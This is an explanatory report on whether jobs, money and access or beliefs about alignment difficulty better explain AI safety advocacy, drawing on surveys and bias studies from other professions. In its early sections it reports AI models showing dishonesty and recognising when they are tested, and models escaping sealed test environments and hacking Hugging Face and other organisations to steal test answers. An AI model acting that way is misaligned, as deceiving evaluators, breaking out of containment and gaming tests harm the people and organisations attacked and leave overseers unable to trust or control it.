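# Do jobs, money and access explain AI safety advocacy better than beliefs about how hard alignment is?

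## Advocacy stances, beliefs about alignment difficulty, and the jobs people hold

AI safety advocacy is the attempt to persuade governments and companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates include academics, charity workers, legislators, street protesters and staff at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies in the wider debate over AI. Even people who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, including by causing human extinction, ask for very different things. Some want companies to publish their safety tests, while others want governments to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

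These advocates may disagree about how hard alignment is, or their employers, shareholdings, funders and government contacts may shape what they conclude or are willing to say.

### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Reliability is mainly what makes this hard, because developers can observe a model only in the situations they think to set up, and people then use it in others.

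Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in late 2025, found it measurably safer than earlier models, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The audit also found some dishonesty and a tendency towards "evaluation awareness", which means that the model could recognise when it was being tested. A model with different aims from those its developers wanted will also behave well if it recognises the test, and the difference may show only in ordinary use. The audit did not show that Opus 4.5 was hiding anything, but good results could not rule that out. Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said of AI systems in general, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters", in a remark that Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in July 2026.

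People who think alignment is manageable expect better tests, more careful training and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings to close this gap. Those who think it is very hard expect the gap to widen, because more capable models are also better at spotting tests. NPR (2025) reported that some of them think machine learning, the method behind ChatGPT, has made alignment harder.

A person's difficulty belief is their stated view of how hard alignment is, and a common stand-in for it is the probability they give to catastrophe from misaligned AI. Estimates vary widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing and very pessimistic research group, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance of 90% or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his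 estimate above 10% within the decade, according to The State of AI, and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

A person's probability of catastrophe is only a rough stand-in for how hard they think alignment is, because it also includes a forecast of how people will behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Two people could therefore think alignment equally hard and give different numbers because one of them trusts the labs more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, raised his odds that the world would choose wisely largely because lab employees had signed a joint statement in July 2026, which did not make alignment itself any easier.

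### From voluntary promises to a ban

An advocacy stance is what a person publicly asks governments or companies to do about AI risk. Milder stances ask for voluntary company commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies signed a White House Accord in the autumn of 2026. Of the parties to the debate, the White House comes closest to relying on such commitments. However, companies can withdraw them. Anthropic, for example, has removed a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks of its models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

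Transparency laws turn some of these promises into duties by requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, supports such laws. The White House pressed him to drop his transparency bill, according to the advocacy group Encode AI, and he later won a state Senate seat. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support. As late as January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei calling transparency legislation "the right place to start".

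A stronger demand is that any lab whose model fails a test must pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how labs could do this together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wants the law to require labs that cannot meet safety requirements to pause frontier training until they can. Amodei moved in this direction in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed giving the government power to block a model's release and requiring outside testing for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three).

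If such a power covered only release, it would not reach models that a company has yet to release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them still unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nobody had told the models to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had removed their guardrails for the exercise. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that month, would let the government suspend development and internal use as well as release.

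Other advocates want governments to have the means to slow all the labs together. They reason that a lab that slows down alone merely hands the lead to a rival, so any slowdown needs an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps to it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer took this stance in August 2026 when he backed the employees' July statement (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). OpenAI had already called for an international body able to slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond calling for the means to slow development and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown must happen.

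The strictest proposal is a ban on superintelligence. Soares is its best-known current advocate, and the title of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes the argument. A related proposal is to ban recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI without human involvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters called for this ban outside Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026.

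One person can hold several of these stances at once and move between them quickly. Amodei went from calling for transparency to calling for compulsory testing and then a slowdown in about nine months. He conceded in June that the earlier measures had never been enough and had only seemed like the most that was possible. So a stance reflects a judgement about politics as well as a belief about AI, and someone asking for a mild law may privately want a much stronger one.

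### The jobs people hold

A person's institutional position consists of their employer, financial stake, source of funding and access to policymakers. A lab employee has a salary, colleagues and usually shares that vest, or become theirs, only after some years. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He pointed out that he no longer gained anything by talking up the company's value. A founder with shares has far more at stake and also speaks for the company. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Nolan.

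Funders and grantees work outside the labs, but some have financial ties to them. A funder whose wealth is in AI shares has more to give away when those shares rise. A grantee needs the next grant, and so has some reason to keep their opinions close to the funder's, whatever those are.

A government adviser mostly stands to lose access. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which safety advocates worked within governments, and credits it with transparency and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. An adviser who asks officials for far more than they will consider may not get another meeting. Independent researchers and campaigners don't have that access to lose, but they could lose donors, an audience or their reputation. For example, the co-author of a book predicting that everyone dies would lose some of their reputation if alignment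 turned out to be easy.

All of these are possible conflicts of interest: stakes that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not they do.

### The difficulty explanation and the position explanation

The difficulty explanation holds that people choose policies based on how hard they think alignment is. If alignment is manageable, tests catch most faults and careful developers fix them. The main job of the law is then to make every developer as careful as the best one, and a halt would give up large benefits for little extra safety. If alignment is very hard, passing a test is weak evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe, careful labs fail much as careless ones do, and transparency lets the public see an accident but doesn't prevent it. The remaining option is not to build the model. Mowshowitz (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.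 He writes that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that matters look grim to someone who thinks the problems go well beyond that.

An advocacy stance depends on more than a belief about how hard alignment is. Soares compares AI to a bridge: if engineers disagreed about whether it had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once. On that reasoning, the optimists' figure is enough to justify a halt. Amodei's reply, in effect, is that refusing to build AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The two disagree about how much risk is tolerable, what would be lost by waiting and what rivals would do in the meantime, so they might still disagree about a halt even if they agreed exactly on how hard alignment is. Hubinger works at Anthropic even though he puts the risk above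 10% and says there is no plan for superintelligence.

According to the position explanation, a person's job shapes what they believe or what they say. The job may change their beliefs through the people they spend time with, or through motivated reasoning, which is reaching a conclusion partly because it suits one's interests, usually without noticing. Or the person may keep the same belief but say something milder in public. People have made this general charge for years. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) traced some of the competing policy demands to business revenue and national security. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applied the charge to Amodei, observing that he was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

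The strongest recent evidence that business interests shape advocacy is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and *Politico* published in October 2026. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Under the draft, officials would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to them or to the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the text read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. That suspicion is fair, but Anthropic may also have feared an abusive government, a motive distinct from both beliefs about alignment and a simple wish for profit. Amodei's June essay had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Hashim himself describes the company as the target of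 a capricious executive branch. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on overriding state laws would change.

The position explanation also tends to fit whatever happens. Hashim sees self-interest behind a weak bill. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports, without endorsing it, other critics' view that self-interest drives the loudest warnings, with labs hyping the danger to raise their valuations and win rules that favour the biggest firms. Both could be true, since investors and legislators are different audiences. But if self-interest can produce both alarm and reassurance, testing the explanation requires predicting beforehand which it should produce in a given case. After months of talking to dozens of insiders, the reporters had the impression that people were growing more frightened. That counts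 against deliberate hype but not against motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely believe what they say.

Beliefs can also influence which jobs people take or leave, an effect called selection. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. From outside, selection looks the same as the job shaping people's beliefs, because both result in colleagues who think alike.

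### What "explains better" can mean

Much of the disagreement over the two explanations comes from treating three questions as one. One question is whether a person's employer or their belief about how hard alignment is better predicts their advocacy stance. Employer might be the better predictor even if no job ever changed anyone's mind, because people may choose, or be hired for, jobs that fit the views they already hold.

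Another question is whether jobs cause people's stances, so that the same person, with the same evidence, would ask for something different after moving from a lab to a campaign group. People usually mean this when they accuse someone of arguing for their employer's interests, and it is much harder to find out.

The last concerns the gap between two groups. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of people who think alignment is very hard want a ban, compared with 10% of everyone else, wherever they work. If 10% of lab staff and 80% of campaigners think it is very hard, then 17% of lab staff and 66% of campaigners want a ban. This 49-point gap would vanish if the two groups held the same beliefs, so in that sense beliefs account for all of it. But if their jobs had given them those beliefs, their jobs would have caused the whole gap. The answer also depends on which groups are compared.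 Colleagues at a single lab have the same employer, so the employer cannot explain differences among them, although shares and seniority still might.

Both explanations can therefore be partly true, even of one person. A founder may start a company out of fear of AI and later, with a fortune in its shares, slightly underestimate how much caution is needed.

Neither explanation settles who is right about the risk. A campaigner with strong incentives to warn about AI may be right that alignment is very hard, and a very rich founder may be right that it is manageable. The escapes of 2026 produced a similar disagreement. The Center for AI Safety took the attack on Hugging Face as a demonstration of misalignment. Anthropic, whose own models had hacked three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration better explained its incidents, and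 later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the milder reading, and the non-profit campaigns on AI risk, so both readings need to be checked against the technical record of what the models did.

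## How to tell the explanations apart, with tests from other professions

A person's job and their stance on AI safety can come to match in at least four ways, and only some of these involve the job changing the person's beliefs.

### Four routes to the same match

One explanation is selection, where people's existing views determine which jobs they take, get or leave. Another is influence of the job, where the position changes what they believe. Some of that change may come from learning rather than bias, since lab staff see unreleased models and internal test results. A third is a public–private gap, where only what people say changes. Employees who want a halt may keep quiet to protect their careers, and grantees who doubt one may do the same to protect their grants.

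People who hold the same belief about alignment, want the same outcome and speak honestly may still ask for different things because they disagree about which tactics work. A government adviser may think that demanding a ban will make officials stop listening, while a campaigner may think that the same demand makes a testing law look moderate. Such views match people's jobs because people go where others already use their preferred tactic, or because the work teaches them what officials will accept. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a public–private gap, because an adviser may ask for less than they want either out of fear or because they expect to get more that way.

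### A simple model

The relationship between belief, job and stance can be written as an equation:

stance = a + b × difficulty belief + c × position

Here stance measures how strict a policy a person publicly asks for, and position is 1 for lab employees and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b is the difference in stance between people in the same position whose beliefs differ by one unit, and c is the difference in stance between lab employees and others with the same belief. c includes the effects of both silence and tactics.

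An obvious test is to ask people in both groups about their beliefs and their stances, then estimate b and c together. Statisticians call this controlling for belief. If c comes out close to zero, it is tempting to conclude that jobs don't matter. But that follows only if jobs have no effect on beliefs. Suppose they do have one:

difficulty belief = d + e × position

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

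stance = (a + b × d) + (c + b × e) × position

The full effect of position is therefore c + b × e. Controlling for belief estimates only c and leaves out b × e, the effect position has by changing what people think. If c and b × e have the same sign, as the position explanation predicts, the estimate understates how much the job matters.

### One gap, produced three ways

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of people who think alignment is hard back a halt, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that there are 100 people at labs and 100 in outside groups.

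In case A, selection alone explains the difference between labs and outside groups. Labs hire 20 people who think alignment is hard and 80 who don't, while outside groups hire 80 who do and 20 who don't. At the labs, 14 of the 20 and 16 of the 80 support a halt, or 30% overall. At the outside groups, 56 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 support one, or 60% overall.

In case B, both groups start out evenly split. Working at a lab then persuades 30 people that alignment is manageable, and working outside persuades 30 people that it is hard. The groups end up with the same mix of beliefs as in case A, and support for a halt is again 30% at labs and 60% outside.

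In case C, both groups contain 80 people who think alignment is hard and 20 who don't, before and after they take the job. In each group, 60% privately back a halt. But half of the supporters at the labs say nothing, so public support is again 30% at the labs and 60% in the other group.

| Labs / outside groups (invented numbers) | Thought alignment hard before the job | Think so now | Back a halt in private | Back a halt in public |
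|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: selection | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 30% / 60% | 30% / 60% |
| B: influence of the job | 50% / 50% | 20% / 80% | 30% / 60% | 30% / 60% |
| C: public–private gap | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 60% / 60% | 30% / 60% |

Cases A and B differ only in the first column of figures. In both, b is 50 percentage points, c is zero and e is −0.6, so b × e is −30 points, which is the entire gap. The jobs caused all of that gap in case B and none of it in case A, but a survey of people's current beliefs would give the same results in both. To tell the cases apart, we need evidence of what people believed before they took the job, ideally from dated essays, talks or forecasts, because people may misremember their old views in a way that fits their current ones.

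An anonymous survey would identify case C, because private support for a halt at the labs would be double the public support. Controlling for belief would also reveal a gap in that case, since among people who think alignment is hard, 70% of outsiders would publicly back a halt, compared with 35% of lab staff. Neither method would explain why lab staff stay silent. A survey could help by asking people both which policy they would choose themselves and which policy advocates should ask for. Someone who wants a halt but thinks advocates should ask for something milder may have a tactical reason for staying silent, whatever their employer thinks.

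Real data is harder to interpret because people leave. If a lab of 100 employees starts out evenly split on whether alignment is hard, and 37 of the 50 who think it is hard resign, only 13 of the remaining 63 think it is hard, about a fifth. The lab now has roughly the mix of beliefs in cases A and B, although nobody changed their mind. A study that only reaches current staff would miss the resignations.

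The other is that surveys measure beliefs badly, which can make jobs look more important than they are. Suppose one person in five in case A gives an answer that puts them in the wrong group. Among the people recorded as thinking alignment is hard, 45% of lab staff and 67% of outsiders would back a halt. A researcher who controlled for the recorded answers would report that position matters even among people with the same belief, although in case A it has no effect. This problem is serious because a person's probability of catastrophe is a rough stand-in for their view of alignment. Controlling for belief can therefore mislead in either direction.

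### Assigning experts to a side at random

The cleanest way to separate selection from influence is to assign jobs at random. Nobody can do that at Anthropic, but a group of psychologists did something close to it with expert witnesses.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues first studied real trials of sex offenders. Experts working for the prosecution tended to give the same offender a higher risk score than experts working for the defence. The cause was unclear, according to the team's project report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces. Lawyers might have picked experts whose attitudes already suited them (case A), or the experts might have drifted towards their side once hired (case B).

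In an experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard scoring tools: the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which rates psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for what they believed was a real client. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* gives the details. Of the 118 people who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later to score files for $100 each. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at future paid work. Everyone then scored the same files, and only four people guessed that the job was fake.

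On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings, while ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to judgement. Neither the experts' experience nor their attitudes to sex offenders explained the differences.

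The experts were assigned to sides at random and given identical files, so neither selection nor better information can explain the result. This is the strongest evidence from any profession that a position can change an expert's judgement, and a short conversation and a modest fee were enough to produce the effect. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the three-point gap came from prosecution experts scoring too high and how much from defence experts scoring too low. The experts were also giving their scores to a client, so the experiment could not fully separate a sincere shift in judgement from a wish to please. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

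When the researchers later asked participants about the problem, all agreed that it existed in their field, but most considered themselves relatively free of it. Public-sector clinicians thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. If AI researchers are anything like this, assurances from lab employees or campaigners that their jobs have not swayed them are weak evidence, and their confidence that the other side has been swayed is not much stronger evidence.

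Selection also occurs in this profession. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked American forensic psychologists for their views on the death penalty and whose requests they would accept in capital cases. Of the 206 whose answers she could use, 68% would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence, or the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the people who refused only the prosecution averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 for those who would work for anyone. Neal measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a lawyer asks them. Her survey and the experiment together suggest that selection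 and influence can add to each other, because experts who already lean towards a side choose to work for it and then lean further.

Later experiments have given weaker results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 people with training in judging witness statements to work for the defence, a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or the court. All of them read the same summary of a child abuse case. The groups' ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more weight on evidence against it than the prosecution group did. More than half of the participants were students, they worked online, and they received only course credit or a voucher worth a few euros, so the pull towards a client was probably weaker than in the American study. The sample was also smaller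 than planned. The results still suggest that a position can change which evidence people talk about before it changes their conclusion.

### Central banks and drug companies

Most professions don't allow random assignment, so researchers have had to compare people who work on the same question for different employers. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) did this for quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Central banks run these programmes and also employ many of the economists who evaluate them.

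The researchers collected 54 studies of QE in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Every central bank paper that assessed statistical significance found a significant effect on economic output, compared with half of the academic papers. The average estimated peak effect on output was 1.75% in papers with at least one central bank author and 1.00% in the others. Central bankers also described their findings in more positive language.

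To find out why, Fabo and colleagues looked at careers. Among 33 pairings of a central bank author with a paper, authors who reported larger effects on output had better career outcomes afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist. The sample excluded anyone with no recorded career change within five years, and the link was no longer statistically significant when those people were included.

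They also found an exception at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders had publicly opposed QE. If economists lean towards their employer's view, the Bundesbank's economists should have found weaker effects. On output they did, with estimates 0.88 percentage points below the academics' average. This kind of test is good because it predicts, in advance, a result that runs against the general pattern. Unfortunately, the Bundesbank result rests on only two papers.

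Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek challenged the main result in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023). They pointed out that a few central bank papers reported unusually large effects and that the original method gave these outliers a lot of weight. When they used methods that gave outliers less weight, the gap in the estimated peak effect on output, for QE worth 1% of a country's annual output, fell from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06 with one method and 0.02 with another. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in inflation estimates also mostly lost its significance, while the findings on language and careers held up. Both wrote papers in the sample while working at the Bank of England, so they have the kind of conflict of interest under study. This matters little here, because the original team published its data and anyone can rerun the calculation.

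The size of the gap is therefore in doubt, and its cause even more so. Fabo and colleagues say that economists who believe in government action may choose to work at central banks, but report no evidence for or against this. Central bankers may also know more about QE than academics do. Central bankers used one family of economic models more often than academics did, and the researchers deliberately did not adjust for this difference in their main calculation. An economist who wants a particular answer can choose a model that tends to give it, so adjusting for the choice of model could hide part of the employer's influence, just as controlling for belief can. When the researchers did adjust for it, as a check, they found much the same gap.

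Medicine has far more data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compares company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They could not trace the difference to the usual signs of poor method. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often.

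The review could not rule out selection, in which companies pay for trials of drugs that really are better. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors but had different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

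Most of that effect disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The sponsored trials were much like the others in their patients, doses and length, but those that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. This resembles case C, with the bias coming mostly from results that went unreported. The effect was also smaller after leading journals began, in 2005, to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice. Something similar could happen with AI. If labs published reassuring test results more readily than worrying ones, or if campaigners passed on only the worrying ones, the public would get a skewed picture even if every test was honest.

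### A dangerous job that comes to seem safe

These studies measure how closely people's conclusions match their employers' interests, but reveal little about how people come to sincerely believe what is convenient. In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed a mechanism based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with their choices.

In their model, workers take a hazardous job because it pays more. They then fear an accident, and can reduce that fear by persuading themselves that the job is safe. They do this when the relief is worth more to them than the expected harm from the mistakes the belief will cause. When safety equipment comes on the market, they don't buy it, because they no longer think they need it. In the summary by FEE, an American group that promotes free-market economics, high pay attracts the workers and the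 comforting belief comes afterwards. Because the belief follows the job, this is a theory of how the job influences beliefs. The model also gives governments a reason to require safety equipment that workers would turn down. Amaldoss and Wang (2018), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, list the regulation of hazardous industries among the practical questions that the psychology can help to answer.

Evidence about real workers is less bleak. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, a study of how workers respond to hazard information, cites earlier findings that workers in more dangerous industries tended to see their jobs as more dangerous, and that those who saw a risk earned more for it. Some may have fooled themselves, but as a group they had a rough idea of the danger.

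In finance, professionals do seem to have believed something convenient. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether mid-level managers who worked on turning loans into securities had seen the American housing crash coming, by looking at what they did with their own homes in 2004–2006. A manager who privately expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least not to buy a bigger house. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups bought aggressively. This counts against a gap between their public and private beliefs, since people rarely risk their own homes to keep up a pretence. But it can't show whether optimists about housing went into the business (selection) or the business made them optimistic (influence).

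### What carries over to AI safety

The court experiment is a reason to take the position explanation seriously. Trained people using a structured scoring tool shifted towards a client they had just met, and AI researchers have no comparably reliable tool for scoring the chance of catastrophe. Otzipka and Volbert note earlier work in which experts favoured their own side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Evidence about future AI systems is very ambiguous, so the same thing could easily happen at labs and campaign groups.

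We can't use the size of this effect to estimate how much a lab job sways people in AI safety. A lab job lasts years and may come with shares worth a fortune, which is a much stronger influence than 15 minutes with a lawyer. But the forensic experts had no earlier opinion about the offenders in the files, whereas many people in AI safety had argued for their views in public long before anyone paid them to. It's hard to guess which difference matters more.

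Another difference, probably the most important, is feedback. Factory workers see colleagues get hurt, and doctors eventually find out whether a drug works, which limits how far a convenient belief can drift from the facts. Forecasts about superintelligence get little early feedback, because until it arrives there is no outcome to check them against, and afterwards it is too late for the feedback to be useful. Incidents such as the 2026 escapes from test environments provide some, but people with opposing views have interpreted them in opposing ways. A lab employee who is too relaxed and a campaigner who is too alarmed could both stay wrong for years.

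A mistaken belief about alignment also does less harm to the person who holds it. A factory worker who wrongly believes a machine is safe may lose a hand, but a lab employee who wrongly believes that alignment is manageable barely changes their own chance of dying in a catastrophe, since that depends on what thousands of other people do. Akerlof and Dickens's model predicts that comforting beliefs are more common when they do the believer so little harm. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who wrongly believes that alignment is hopeless. If a needless halt delayed new medicines, everyone would lose out, but that one person's belief would have caused hardly any of the loss.

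The model fits worst on the reason for taking the job. The workers in the model accept a danger for the sake of the pay, but many people at frontier labs came to the work because they were worried about AI. Believing that AI is safe would remove their reason for being there. They may be uncomfortable with the thought that their own work might be making things worse, so dissonance would encourage them to believe that AI is very dangerous and that a careful lab reduces the danger. That belief could also be correct. A campaigner who gave up a career to call for a ban faces a similar temptation to believe that nothing milder could work.

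If that is right, a job at a lab could influence people a good deal without lowering their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Researchers who asked only for that estimate would find little difference between lab staff and outsiders, and might wrongly conclude that the job has no influence. They would also need to ask lab staff whether their employer makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

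## Comparing what people at different employers say they believe

If working at a frontier lab makes people play down the danger, lab staff should give lower estimates of the risk than outsiders do, or support milder rules. Surveys show little evidence of lower estimates and weak evidence of milder views on a few rules. But the two surveys that compare lab staff with outsiders most directly are small and date from 2021 and 2023. The larger, newer ones mostly group researchers at labs such as OpenAI with everyone else in industry.

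### MIRI and OpenAI in 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to people at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

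The first question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second was how likely that outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The second question is closer to alignment difficulty than most survey questions are.

| Answers to the second question | People | Mean | Median |
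|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | some of the 22 below | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 40% | 30% |

OpenAI's staff gave much the same answers as people at the university centres and Open Philanthropy, and MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than anyone else. The MIRI gap is large enough to survive the tiny numbers. If one of the five had answered 30% instead of 80%, MIRI's average would have dropped by only ten points. (Who chooses to work at MIRI probably has a lot to do with it.)

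The OpenAI figure is much less reliable. The 22 people who named other employers came from four organisations, so OpenAI's average is based on a handful of answers. Nobody named DeepMind. The 17 people who gave no employer were more worried than OpenAI's staff, and some of them may have been lab employees who did not want to be identifiable. Bensinger was also a known pessimist, and he acknowledged that this could have influenced the answers.

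A second survey from around the same time suggests how much such details matter. Its organisers wrote to four of the same groups, though not to OpenAI or DeepMind, and got 75 replies. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, below Bensinger's 30%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse and so should have produced higher answers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and the form offered fourteen possible answers below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. If two surveys of such similar people can differ by 20 points, a gap of a few points between OpenAI and everyone else is not good evidence that their beliefs differ.

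People inside the field also misjudged each other's views. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, an online thread of advance guesses, one reader expected answers to the first question to average 40% among MIRI's staff and 7% among everyone else, for an overall average of about 17.5%. The actual average was about 30%. Bensinger guessed too high. He had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, the two labs and the two university centres to give more than 10% on a question like his first, but only 11 of the 19 he could count (58%) did. These errors are a reason for caution when insiders say what lab staff "really" believe.

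The survey is out of date. It was done in 2021, before ChatGPT, when lab employees had much less money at stake. But it found a wide gap between two kinds of safety researcher in how hard they believed alignment to be, and no sign that working at a lab made people complacent.

### What lab staff thought of pausing in 2023

Two years later, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked about policy instead of risk in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, the source of the figure of 93% support for pausing. They invited 92 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 51 replied anonymously. Twenty-five worked at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers counted Microsoft and Meta among these companies, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Another 13 were academics,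 and 13 worked in civil society, at think tanks and other non-profits.

Everyone rated statements about what labs should do on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 50 statements, 20 were optional. The table gives the average ratings for all the statements together and for five on which the groups differed.

| Average agreement (−2 to 2) | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
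|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other labs scrutinise models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tell a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tell affected parties before deploying one | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Tell other labs before deploying one | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Overall, lab staff supported safety practices more than either of the other groups did, and both differences were statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the position explanation, which seems to predict the opposite, because many of the statements were based on things that labs already did or had announced, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. An employee could agree with them simply by approving of their own company. The researchers also suspected that the statements' abstract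 wording had raised agreement in general.

The statistical significance is also weaker than it looks. The researchers compared 2,285 individual ratings from 51 people, about 45 each, so one person who tends to answer "strongly agree" counts about 45 times. A test that treated each person as one observation would have 51 observations instead of 2,285.

Lab staff agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but apparently with less conviction than everyone else. They averaged 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the others. If all respondents had chosen one of the two "agree" options, those averages would mean that 40% of lab staff agreed strongly, compared with 90% of the others.

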